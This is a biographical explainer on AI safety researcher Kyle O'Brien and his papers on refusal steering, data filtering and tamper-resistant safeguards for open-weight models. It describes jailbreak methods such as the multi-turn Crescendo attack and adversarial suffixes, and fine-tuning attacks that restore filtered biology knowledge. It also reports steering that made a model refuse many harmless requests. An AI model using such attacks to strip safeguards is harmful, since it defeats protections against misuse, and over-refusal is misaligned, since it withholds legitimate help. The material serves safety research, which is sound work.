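# Kyle O'Brien: from Microsoft to EleutherAI and Geodesic Research

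## Who is Kyle O'Brien, and how did he come to work on AI safety full-time?

Kyle O'Brien is a machine-learning researcher who studies how a language model's training text affects its safety. He is a founding member of technical staff at Geodesic Research, a small non-profit in Cambridge, England. There he leads the work on alignment pretraining, which means choosing training text so that a model is disposed to behave well before anyone turns it into an assistant. He is best known for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper he wrote with Casper and colleagues. The team removed documents on dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications) from a model's training data, and found that an attacker then had great difficulty restoring the knowledge through further training.

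O'Brien did that work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open language models, datasets and evaluation tools. Its *Staff* page gives its purpose as "supporting open AI science". Most of his co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches safeguards for them. Geodesic Research, which is much younger than either, was founded in July 2025 by Puria Radmard, a doctoral student in theoretical neuroscience, and Cameron Tice, who had just finished a master's degree at Cambridge. In a funding proposal, Geodesic said it aimed to become "the safety organization responsible for securing pretraining", the first and largest stage of a model's training.

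### Microsoft by day, EleutherAI by night

O'Brien came to research from software engineering. He spent five years as an engineer at Microsoft, according to the *Our Fellows* page of ERA, a fellowship he later joined. He left in 2025, so he must have started around 2020. He began research on nights and weekends in 2022, after reading OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and getting into effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where effort does the most good and have long taken AI risk seriously. The short biographies from ERA and Geodesic don't include his education or his team at Microsoft.

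The earliest of the five papers on his profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The team released 16 language models of very different sizes, all trained on public text in the same order, with 154 saved snapshots of each so that others could study how a model changes as it learns. O'Brien is the fifth of thirteen authors, listed under EleutherAI, and it is unclear how much of the work was his. One of the paper's case studies closely resembles his later work. The team went back to a late point in training, changed most of the pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and retrained the last 7% or 21% of the run. Scores on a benchmark of gender bias fell. His best-known papers also involve changing part of the training text, retraining, and measuring the effects, but they use whole training runs instead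 of the final stretch.

By the summer of 2024, O'Brien had a more scientific title at Microsoft. On 28 August he presented a paper at Arize AI's *Community Paper Reading* (2024), an online seminar. He introduced himself as "an Applied Scientist at Microsoft and a community researcher at Eleuther AI", according to the transcript Welsh published in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*.

Because O'Brien had two affiliations, the title pages of his papers are unreliable evidence of where he worked. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) listed him only under EleutherAI in a version from the same month as the seminar, when he was clearly a Microsoft employee. He presumably did that work in the evenings. That autumn, he led a project at Microsoft on getting a chatbot to refuse more unsafe requests by adjusting its internal activity.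 The resulting paper, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), gave a Microsoft email address for him in November, and its co-authors included Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer. The May 2025 revision lists O'Brien under EleutherAI instead.

Given his habits, that change alone wouldn't prove that he had left Microsoft. But according to ERA's biography, he lost his job in a layoff "earlier this year". The same text appears on ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* page, so he left in the first half of 2025. He already had a respectable publication record for someone with a full-time job: *Pythia* had appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, and ML Anthology lists three more papers, one in a journal in 2024 and two at ICLR, a leading conference, in 2025.

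None of those three papers involved choosing a large model's pretraining data, and the seminar transcript contains a fair explanation of why. O'Brien told the audience that when a model has learned something false or dangerous, one could in principle find the documents responsible, change the dataset and train the model again. But finding the documents is hard, and retraining is "beyond the reach of many practitioners", who often start from a model that another organisation built. So he and his co-authors studied changes to finished models, which take fewer resources. Within a year, he was choosing pretraining data and training models on it.

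### 2025: a contract, a fellowship and a new organisation

After the layoff, O'Brien took a contract with EleutherAI and AISI, which he had finished by the time ERA wrote its biography of him. The contract almost certainly produced *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* has ten authors, of whom seven were at AISI and three (O'Brien, Quentin Anthony and Stella Biderman) were at EleutherAI. Anthony and Biderman had both worked on *Pythia*. O'Brien shares first authorship with AISI's Stephen Casper.

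O'Brien spent the summer of 2025 in Cambridge on an ERA research fellowship, advertised as a paid, in-person programme running for eight weeks, from 29 June to 24 August, for aspiring researchers who wanted to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. His project was titled "Deep Forgetting: Gradient Ascent During Pretraining Produces Tamper-Resistant Unlearning". Unlearning means making a model lose knowledge it has acquired, and a safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives when someone modifies the model. The project complemented *Deep Ignorance*, which came out in August during the fellowship. Gradient ascent uses documents that filtering would keep away from the model altogether, but trains on them in reverse, so that the model gets worse at predicting them.

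On Bluesky on 31 October, O'Brien (2025) called the fellowship "my gateway into pursuing AGI safety research full-time" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks). His praise calls for slight caution because he was encouraging people to apply, and he announced in the same post that he would be a research manager for ERA's coming winter fellowships. "Gateway" is also not quite the right word, because he had already completed a safety contract and, by ERA's own account, had turned to safety full-time after losing his job. He seems to have got his next job through the fellowship, along with some advice on getting noticed. A testimonial from a 2025 fellow on ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page credits the programme with "a big counterfactual impact on Deep Ignorance", because people there urged the fellow to show the work to staff at the leading AI companies.

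The job was at Geodesic Research. Tice had been a research manager at ERA, and in a 2026 post on its research plans, Geodesic thanked the fellowship for connecting O'Brien to the rest of the team and an early funder for making it possible to hire him. Neither of the organisation's accounts gives a start date, but he must have joined between the end of the fellowship in August 2025 and January 2026, when Geodesic published its first large study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice, Radmard and colleagues. That paper lists O'Brien at Geodesic, as the last of six authors. His earlier work had used little compute to repair other people's models, whereas his forum profile describes Geodesic as "a new lab focused on compute-intensive safety research".

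### From raw text to a released model

*Deep Ignorance* trained a baseline model on unfiltered text, and *Alignment Pretraining* reused that checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) as its own baseline. The model's training, from raw text to chatbot, included each of the stages that O'Brien's work depends on.

The model began as 6.9 billion parameters with no knowledge in them, arranged in the same architecture as the *Pythia* model of that size. Pretraining came first. The team ran 500 billion tokens through the model, a token being a word or a piece of one, from a public collection of web text called DCLM. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

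$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really did come next. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the right tokens. Nothing in the formula distinguishes grammar from virology, or either of them from a novelist's idea of how a robot behaves: whatever helps to predict the text, the model has a reason to pick up. (The gradient ascent in O'Brien's fellowship project pushes this same quantity up, on documents chosen for forgetting.)

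Midtraining, which *Deep Ignorance* calls annealing, is shorter and uses better material. In the recipe that Tice and colleagues followed, it used 50 billion tokens: 25 billion from long DCLM documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality dataset called ClimbMix, and one billion from multiple-choice questions, to familiarize the model with the format of later tests. The researchers also reset the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters, and increased the amount of text the model can process at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

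Midtraining was not common knowledge among safety researchers when O'Brien started using it. In a forum comment, he said his impression was that he and his team were among the first in that community to learn about it, by closely reading a paper on Olmo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. He still regularly meets people who haven't heard of it, though fewer than before. The term's boundaries are also vague. Tice and colleagues use "pretraining data" loosely for all the unstructured text a model sees before post-training, including in midtraining, so "alignment pretraining" can refer to an intervention in pretraining or midtraining. O'Brien also says he heard from Nathan Lambert, who used to lead post-training for Olmo, that the line between midtraining and the first step of post-training is blurring.

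The developers now have a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and doesn't tend to answer questions. The *Deep Ignorance* models stop here because that paper tested them with single questions, which a base model can handle. For *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers went on to post-training. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations. There were 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them concerned with safety, and each was used twice, for about 4 billion tokens in total. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. They used 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of them about safety.

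Pretraining supplied about 91 per cent of the base model's training tokens, and midtraining supplied the rest. Supervised fine-tuning then added less than one per cent to that total. Pretraining also accounts for most of the expense. Training one of these base models takes about 20,000 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, which is more than two years. At 6.9 billion parameters, the models are tiny by the standards of the leading companies. They are still far larger than anything a person can train at home on weekends, and O'Brien's move into this kind of research depended on joining organisations that could pay for it.

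The last stage is release, when the developer decides whether to publish the model's parameters, also called weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model, it can monitor inputs and outputs, block those it doesn't want, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If it publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it privately and train it further. A developer that publishes the weights doesn't have to publish the training data, although *Pythia* and *Deep Ignorance* released both.

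O'Brien has spent much of his career on the open side of this divide, and when he announced his fellowship he said he wanted the community to keep benefiting from open models as they become more capable. He and his colleagues say these models make research and scrutiny easier and spread power more widely. They also estimate that, as of 2025, open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so any dangerous capabilities of the best closed systems will probably be available for download before long. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anyone who has the weights can switch off any filter the developer placed around the model, then train it on whatever they like. The developer can therefore influence the model only through what it puts into the weights, or leaves out of them, before release.

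## What did he study before he turned to training data?

In most of his research before 2025, O'Brien took a finished model and looked for a way to change its behaviour using little computing power. The most ambitious attempt was the Microsoft project on refusal. The altered chatbot refused dangerous requests more often, but it also refused many harmless ones and got worse at school maths.

### Finding a refusal feature

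Developers usually teach a chatbot to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples. This takes time and money, and the training often doesn't work on requests that look unlike the examples, such as an elaborate role-play or a series of messages that gradually leads up to the real request. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a control that an operator could use to increase refusals while the model was running, without retraining it. They tried it on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training.

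A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activation vector, which every layer updates and passes on. The list is hard for a person to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites it in a longer, mostly empty form. Its encoder E turns the activation vector x into a feature vector z, and its decoder D tries to rebuild x from z:

$$z = E(x), \qquad \hat{x} = D(z)$$

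Training brings $\hat{x}$ as close to x as possible while allowing only a few entries of z to be nonzero. In this autoencoder, z had 24,576 entries, eight times as many as x, and at most 32 could be nonzero for any one token. This limit leads many entries to each respond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. Researchers call these entries features, though it remains an open question whether they match anything the model computes with. The team trained its autoencoder on the output of Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer, using about 2 billion tokens of web text, chat logs and jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to trick a model out of its safety training). This took about a week on a single chip.

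To find candidate features behind refusal, the researchers gave Phi-3 Mini a single prompt asking how to make a Molotov cocktail and noted the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then turned up each feature separately on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many framed as fiction or hypothetical questions. Features 22373 and 20528 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, and the team chose 22373, the more aggressive of the two, for its main experiments. The 250 prompts came from the same test set the team later used for its headline results, so those results may make the chosen features look slightly better than they are.

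To clamp a feature is to set its entry in z to a fixed number c, whatever the encoder computed. The team decoded the edited vector and added back the part of x that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Since the decoder in this kind of autoencoder is linear, the result simplifies to

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's natural value and $d_i$ is the direction in activation space that the decoder assigns to it. Clamping Feature 22373 to 12 therefore pushes the model's activations along one fixed direction until the feature stands at 12, and it does so for a bread recipe as much as for a bomb recipe. The numbers 10 and 12 mean nothing outside this particular autoencoder. The team picked them by trial, and on a different model a clamp of 2.5 already had a large effect.

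### What the extra refusals cost

The last column of the table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%.

| Setting | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% |
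| Feature 20528 clamped to 12 | 79.10% | 19.47% | 57.51% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 12, flagged prompts only | 85.90% | 9.10% | 66.19% |

At a clamp of 10, refusals rose by 32 points on unsafe prompts and almost 35 on safe ones, so the steered model was no better than the original at telling the two kinds apart. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals by another 5 points on unsafe prompts and 28 on safe ones, and lowered the MMLU score by 23 points. Feature 20528 looks like the better tradeoff, since it increased refusals by 21 points on unsafe prompts and 13 on safe ones, but it still lowered the MMLU score by 11 points.

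The steered model scored lower on exams because it gave more wrong answers. The team checked the benchmark answers and found no refusals. The model picked option C far more often than before, and it lost accuracy in mathematics as well as in subjects with grim content. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell from 82.50% to 35.56% at a clamp of 12.

The researchers then clamped a feature unrelated to safety, number 216, which makes the model bring up Western philosophy. Accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature, and the model credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". This is good evidence that steering with such features causes the damage in general, and that refusal isn't especially closely linked to knowledge. When the team ran the model on the autoencoder's reconstructions without clamping anything,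 MMLU fell by only about 2 points and the maths score rose, so the autoencoder alone doesn't explain the damage either. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Steering raised its refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.81% to 79.97% and cut its maths accuracy from 78.85% to 60.65%.

The team also tested longer conversations with Crescendo, an automated attack in which a second language model starts with innocent questions and has up to ten turns to coax out something harmful. Averaged over five harmful goals, the attack succeeded 32.58% of the time against the steered model and 29.36% of the time against a model with a plain system prompt, a standing instruction to behave responsibly and stop engaging with users who kept pushing. The difference is small and the measurement is shaky. In another experiment in the same paper, attacks succeeded 71.2% of the time against the same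 system prompt, which the team attributed to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. But a system prompt is only a few sentences long and barely affected the exam scores, so steering needed to do clearly better. It didn't do so here, though it did beat the prompt on single WildGuard requests.

Steering worked best against a narrower kind of attack, in which an algorithm searches for a string of characters that makes the model start its reply with "Sure". Clamping both refusal features to 4, a mild setting, cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.75% to 13%. The model's MMLU score fell by 3 points, and its maths score did not fall.

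The last row of the table shows the most practical version, in which a separate classifier reads each prompt first and steering switches on only if the classifier flags the prompt as unsafe. This keeps most of the benefit of steering while avoiding most of its drawbacks. The result probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the classifier came from WildGuard's creators and the team used the same model to judge whether Phi-3 Mini had refused. An operator with a classifier that good could also just block the flagged prompts. The team suggested saving steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure.

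The paper's assessment of steering became more negative over time. In the abstract of November 2024, O'Brien and colleagues called steering a promising approach but said its side effects needed more research. In July 2025, they presented the work at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the new abstract, they described "a fundamental tension" between safety gains and general ability and said that researchers had to understand the trade-off before anyone deployed the technique. Researchers at Anthropic, who had steered Claude 3 Sonnet to reduce social bias, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time as the first version. None of this work explains why steering one feature does such wide damage. Users of an open-weight model could also switch the steering off.

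### Earlier repairs to finished models

O'Brien's first paper as lead author, *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, changed the input to text classifiers without changing the classifiers themselves. These small models sort text into categories such as toxic and non-toxic, and they often fail on writing unlike their training data. O'Brien and colleagues gave a larger language model 16 examples of the kind of text the classifier was trained on and had it rewrite each new input in that style four times. They then ran the classifier on the original and the four rewrites, and combined the five predictions by averaging or by vote.

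For BERT, a widely used classifier of the time, accuracy on unfamiliar text rose by an average of 4.48 percentage points. T5, a larger model, gained 2.66 points, and Falcon, which was larger still, lost 0.67. Because rewriting is expensive, the team also tried it only on inputs where BERT was unsure, which cut the number of rewrites by more than half and kept most of the gain. Even then, the method was of limited use. On unfamiliar toxic text, the rewriting model got 71.76% right when the team had it classify the text directly, while BERT got 61.06% right with the rewrites. As large models became cheaper, there was less reason to use the small classifier.

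In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, the paper he presented at the August 2024 seminar, O'Brien was one of three equal first authors with Arinbjörn Kolbeinsson and Tianjin Huang. They asked what happens when a developer applies several repairs to the same model. They took three kinds: editing individual facts, compressing the model so that it runs more cheaply, and unlearning. If $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are two interventions on a model f, and κ is a score for how well one of them worked, then their measure of order sensitivity is

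$$\left|\kappa(\phi_j(\phi_i(f))) - \kappa(\phi_i(\phi_j(f)))\right|$$

An order sensitivity of 0 means that the order makes no difference. Across 417 combinations, order often mattered a lot, and compression tended to spoil both edits and unlearning. The most extreme case paired one editing method with gradient ascent, the reverse training used in O'Brien's later fellowship project. Its order sensitivity for successful edits was 1.0, the maximum, which means the edits worked perfectly in one order and failed completely in the other. General exam scores often did not reflect such failures. For instance, pruning a model with one popular method could interfere badly with its edits, yet its MMLU score was the same in either order.

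Gradient ascent did poorly at unlearning too, because it tended to wreck the model's grasp of language along with the target knowledge. A method called RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the target topic, worked much better. The team measured unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A model that has forgotten the material should score 25%, the same as guessing. The team warned that WMDP was an imperfect test of whether a model had really lost the knowledge. O'Brien used its biology questions again in *Deep Ignorance*.

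### How models memorise their training text

Two of his earlier papers were about training text. He had a small part in the first, *Pythia*. According to its list of contributions, he tested several of the models on standard benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt and with five. He later reused the *Pythia* architecture in *Deep Ignorance*.

Biderman and colleagues also tested whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it meets late in training. They found that memorised passages were spread evenly through the run, contrary to what several of them had expected. A developer therefore can't prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text to the beginning or the end. They also found that, from a little under halfway through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters answered factual questions more accurately when the key terms had appeared more often in the text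 so far.

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), Prashanth, Deng and colleagues divided the text that language models memorise into three kinds. They counted a passage as memorised if a *Pythia* model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. A model recites text that has at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences. It reconstructs text that follows an obvious pattern, such as ascending numbers, which it could complete without having seen that text before. It recollects the rest, reproducing it after only a few exposures. O'Brien was one of four equal first authors. He did the initial literature review, built the code that measured how predictable each passage was to the model, designed several figures and helped manage the project.

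Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size, but recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of it in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Extra copies made a rare passage more likely to be memorised, but made hardly any difference once a passage had passed the six-copy threshold. To check that the categories were useful, the team tried to predict which passages a model would memorise. Three statistical models, one per category, generally did better than a single model for all passages, although they were imprecise on recollection. Later researchers have tried other categories. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained neural networks to recognise types of memorisation and scored many groupings. One that kept recitation and reconstruction apart scored about 63, and one that merged reconstruction with recollection scored about 80, though the networks also had one fewer category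 to tell apart.

The growth of recollection is awkward for anyone who hopes to keep a subject out of a model by deleting documents, because a large model may still reproduce the few that slip through. However, repeating 32 tokens word for word is a much narrower ability than answering questions about a subject, and no one had tried to remove a topic from the *Pythia* models' training data.

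## What did Deep Ignorance show, and why does he now think it too optimistic?

*Deep Ignorance* was an attempt to protect open-weight models by keeping dangerous knowledge out of them from the start. Safeguards added in post-training leave most of the knowledge in the weights, so further training can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues looked at earlier attempts at tamper-resistant safeguards and concluded that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of further training. They expected attackers to have a much harder time with a model that had never learned the material.

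Stella Biderman had the original idea, according to the paper's contributions statement. O'Brien led the pretraining and filtering. Casper led the work on rival safeguards and on the attacks, and he and O'Brien wrote much of the paper.

### The filter

The team had more than 400 million documents to check, so it needed a method that used much less compute than running a large language model on all of them. It started with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from 24,453 documents of biothreat proxy knowledge, harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. Documents with fewer than two blocked terms went straight into the training set. The rest could go on to ModernBERT, a small text classifier that the team had trained on 198,184 examples. It estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted material, and the team discarded documents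 that scored above a set threshold.

The paper illustrates the two stages with three one-line documents, in which a single blocked word sends a document to the classifier. "Albert Camus was a French-Algerian philosopher" contains no blocked word, so it passes without a classifier check. A reminder to cover your cough contains "pathogens", so the classifier checks it and lets it pass. The classifier also checks a text that begins "The steps needed to create a pathogen include" and rejects it.

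Since over 90% of documents never reached the classifier, filtering used only about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. For both of its main filtered models, the team used the blocklist alone on the pretraining data. This removed 8.42% of documents, which must have included plenty of harmless health advice. In midtraining, the "strong filter" again used only the blocklist and removed 9.36% of documents, while the "weak filter" added the classifier and removed 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had passed, so that the model still saw a similar amount of science. O'Brien later described this step as subtle but important, because it prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge.

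### What the filtered models knew

The team trained all the 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same recipe and varied only the data, so it could attribute differences in their scores to the filtering.

The test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark O'Brien had used in his earlier work on unlearning. It has a flaw that matters here: always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, far above chance. O'Brien therefore led the work on two cleaner versions. One kept the 868 questions that three other models could not all guess from the answers alone. The other, with 1,076 questions, was a fill-in test, in which the model never saw the options side by side. For a question q, the team scored each possible answer a separately, by roughly

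$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

where |a| is the answer's length, and took the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. This made it much harder to do well by comparing the options and spotting the odd one out.

On the fill-in test, the filtered models scored close to chance. The team saw no loss of unrelated ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. In a summary for EleutherAI's blog, however, O'Brien and colleagues mentioned slight drops on MMLU with the strong filter. They were surprised that removing so much text did so little harm, and came to think filtering too little was a more common problem than filtering too much.

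### How the safeguard held up

The main rival was circuit breaking, a post-training method that trains small add-ons to the model. If h(x) is the model's original internal activation on a text x and h′(x) is the activation afterwards, the training aims for

$$h'(x) \approx h(x) \ \text{on harmless text}, \qquad h'(x)\cdot h(x) \approx 0 \ \text{on harmful text}$$

On harmful text, the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, which should destroy the information later layers would have used. The team also tried a version trained against simulated attacks on the activations. In the table, a low score means the safeguard is working, and the baseline is the unfiltered model with no safeguard.

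| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Below baseline | Lower still |
| Fill-in questions | Near chance | Slightly higher |
| Further training on harmless text | No change | Knowledge soon returned |
| Further training on biothreat proxy papers | Rose, but stayed below baseline | Soon back near baseline |
| Relevant passage supplied in the prompt | Close to baseline | Much lower |
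| Further training and passage supplied | Failed | Failed |

In the paper's best-known result, the filtered models still had less biothreat knowledge than the baseline after 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat proxy papers, or about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much tampering as the post-training safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, so a well-meaning user could remove it by accident.

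The team chose to call this resistance because it did not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone who can train for 100 steps can almost certainly train for thousands more at little extra cost. They had more hope that attackers would lack data, since WMDP had cost its creators over $200,000 and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble. This is plausible for an amateur but less so for a well-funded group. The team left later research to determine how much effort such an attack would take.

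Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model did little better than chance without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a passage about biology and answer a question on it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model fixed this weakness, but further training undid the fix. No combination of defences held up when further training was combined with relevant text in the prompt.

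The team also tried teaching models false biology, using proxy papers that Claude had rewritten to be false. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspected that even false papers made a model familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

Filtering also seems to work better on some problems than on others. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues speculated that technical knowledge depends on precise facts from a small share of documents, whereas being rude or going along with a harmful request doesn't require any particular fact. This explanation fits the evidence they had.

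These results come from small base models, which were weaker than other open models of their size, and from multiple-choice questions on harmless material. They do not establish whether the same filter would keep the filtered knowledge out of a much larger model, or whether a model with a low WMDP-Bio score would be of no practical help to an attacker.

### Mixed results at the AI companies

Anthropic published its own study in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They called this a 33% reduction because they counted only the part of the score above chance:

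$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and the filtered one still had two-thirds as much. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The study therefore supports the idea that filtering can leave other abilities intact, but it gives much weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* that filtering can remove the targeted knowledge thoroughly. They left resistance to further training for future work.

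They also had trouble choosing a filter. Of their classifiers, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial examples. But when they used a prompted classifier as a second check on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than an unfiltered one. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the artificial examples.

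O'Brien was pleased that Anthropic had reached the same broad conclusion, but said it was hard to square with "OpenAI's negative results". He almost certainly meant *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, which concerns the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI had reused a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount of data it included from several biology datasets. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite this work as a case where filtering proved ineffective, and suggest that the details of a filter may matter a great deal. The result doesn't directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half the available biology data may well learn most of what the other half would have taught it. Still, it shows that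 a company can truthfully say it filtered its data without having achieved much.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether, or how thoroughly, AI companies filter their training data. Biderman told Fortune (2025) that the large companies were "incredibly secretive" and might or might not be doing it. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

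### Could a capable model work it out anyway?

When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance* on an online forum in 2025, one commenter objected that a model might rebuild the missing knowledge from what remained. Ordinary science, news reports and fiction contain scattered information about any dangerous subject, and a model that reasons well could put it together. Preventing this for certain would require removing so much science, or so much reasoning ability, that the model would be useless. Another commenter thought a model so easy to keep ignorant could not be very intelligent.

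*Deep Ignorance* can't settle this, because its models were too weak to attempt such a reconstruction. The result of a particular experiment is harder to deduce than a general method is to reinvent, and many WMDP-Bio questions are about such results. The objection therefore gets stronger as models improve, and a low score on a test of facts provides little reassurance against it.

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific material had made little difference, and a filter broad enough to work would probably have deprived the model of a great deal of useful biology and chemistry. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools.

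O'Brien replied that he wanted to see more evidence. He asked how carefully Anthropic had filtered the data, whether it had replaced what it removed with harmless biology, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He accepted that it would be hard to make simple filters precise, but proposed a way to avoid the harm to science. A company could train one filtered model for nearly everyone, then train a copy on the missing material and offer it only to registered users such as biologists.

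Another participant in the discussion thought that even with a perfect filter, a model could still find the information by searching the web. A company would then need some way to stop the model from using what it found, which would make the filter unnecessary. This is a good argument when the company runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien pointed out that open-weight models have no such protection, and said their developers still need filtering until someone finds post-training safeguards that survive tampering.

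Anthropic has since described GRAM, another approach to controlling access to dual-use abilities. The company has not tested GRAM on its largest models or applied it to any version of Claude, and it acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate.

### "Too rosy"

By autumn 2026, O'Brien was more worried about people trusting filtering too much than dismissing it. In a forum post, he said he feared that *Deep Ignorance* had "painted a too rosy picture". He thought the paper had focused too much on what filtering could do, and should have stressed that filtering is insufficient once an attacker has the weights. Attackers can train the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

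O'Brien singled out a footnote in the 2025 version. In it, Deep Ignorance claimed that a model that could find harmful information with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the tool directly. The version published at ICLR in 2026 omits the footnote from that passage. O'Brien now says he had based his thinking too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. As a counterexample, he said that he knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker who can look everything up may likewise benefit from a system that does much of the work.

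O'Brien now gives more weight to a weakness that Deep Ignorance had already reported, but his reassessment doesn't overturn any of the paper's measurements. The 2025 abstract said that filtered models could use dangerous information in their prompts, and the EleutherAI summary called for safeguards that would stop them from reasoning about it. In 2025, it was possible to treat this weakness as one limitation among several. But if agents can search for information, read it and act on it, the weakness affects the most likely way of misusing a model.

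O'Brien now wants open-weight developers to invest heavily and immediately in techniques that prevent a model from learning the target knowledge or reasoning about it in context, even after tampering. He thinks this needs new science, and that scaling up known methods won't be enough. He thinks aggressive filtering might work for a while, but not as models become more capable. He still hopes that open models survive, partly because independent safety researchers need them. He plans to write about the episode as a case of well-meant safety research that could do more harm than good.

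He had already helped set out much of this research agenda as the second of 22 authors on *Open Technical Problems*, which lists 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process sufficiently burdensome. Their proposals include better tests of tampering, staged releases, and ways to trace modified copies. They also ask whether filtering can work when a dangerous skill is closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to defensive security.

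### The replies, and the case of Kimi

One person replying to O'Brien's post had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. Another said there was little to worry about because companies that advertise filtering tend to release poor models under a famous name. A third had become more optimistic about filtering.

O'Brien answered with the example of the Chinese company Moonshot AI and its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. In the Reuters article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Baptista (2026) reported that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement learning environments. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate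 doubled, but the model still did better than its predecessor. O'Brien thought these results were weak and observed that the headline conveyed none of this.

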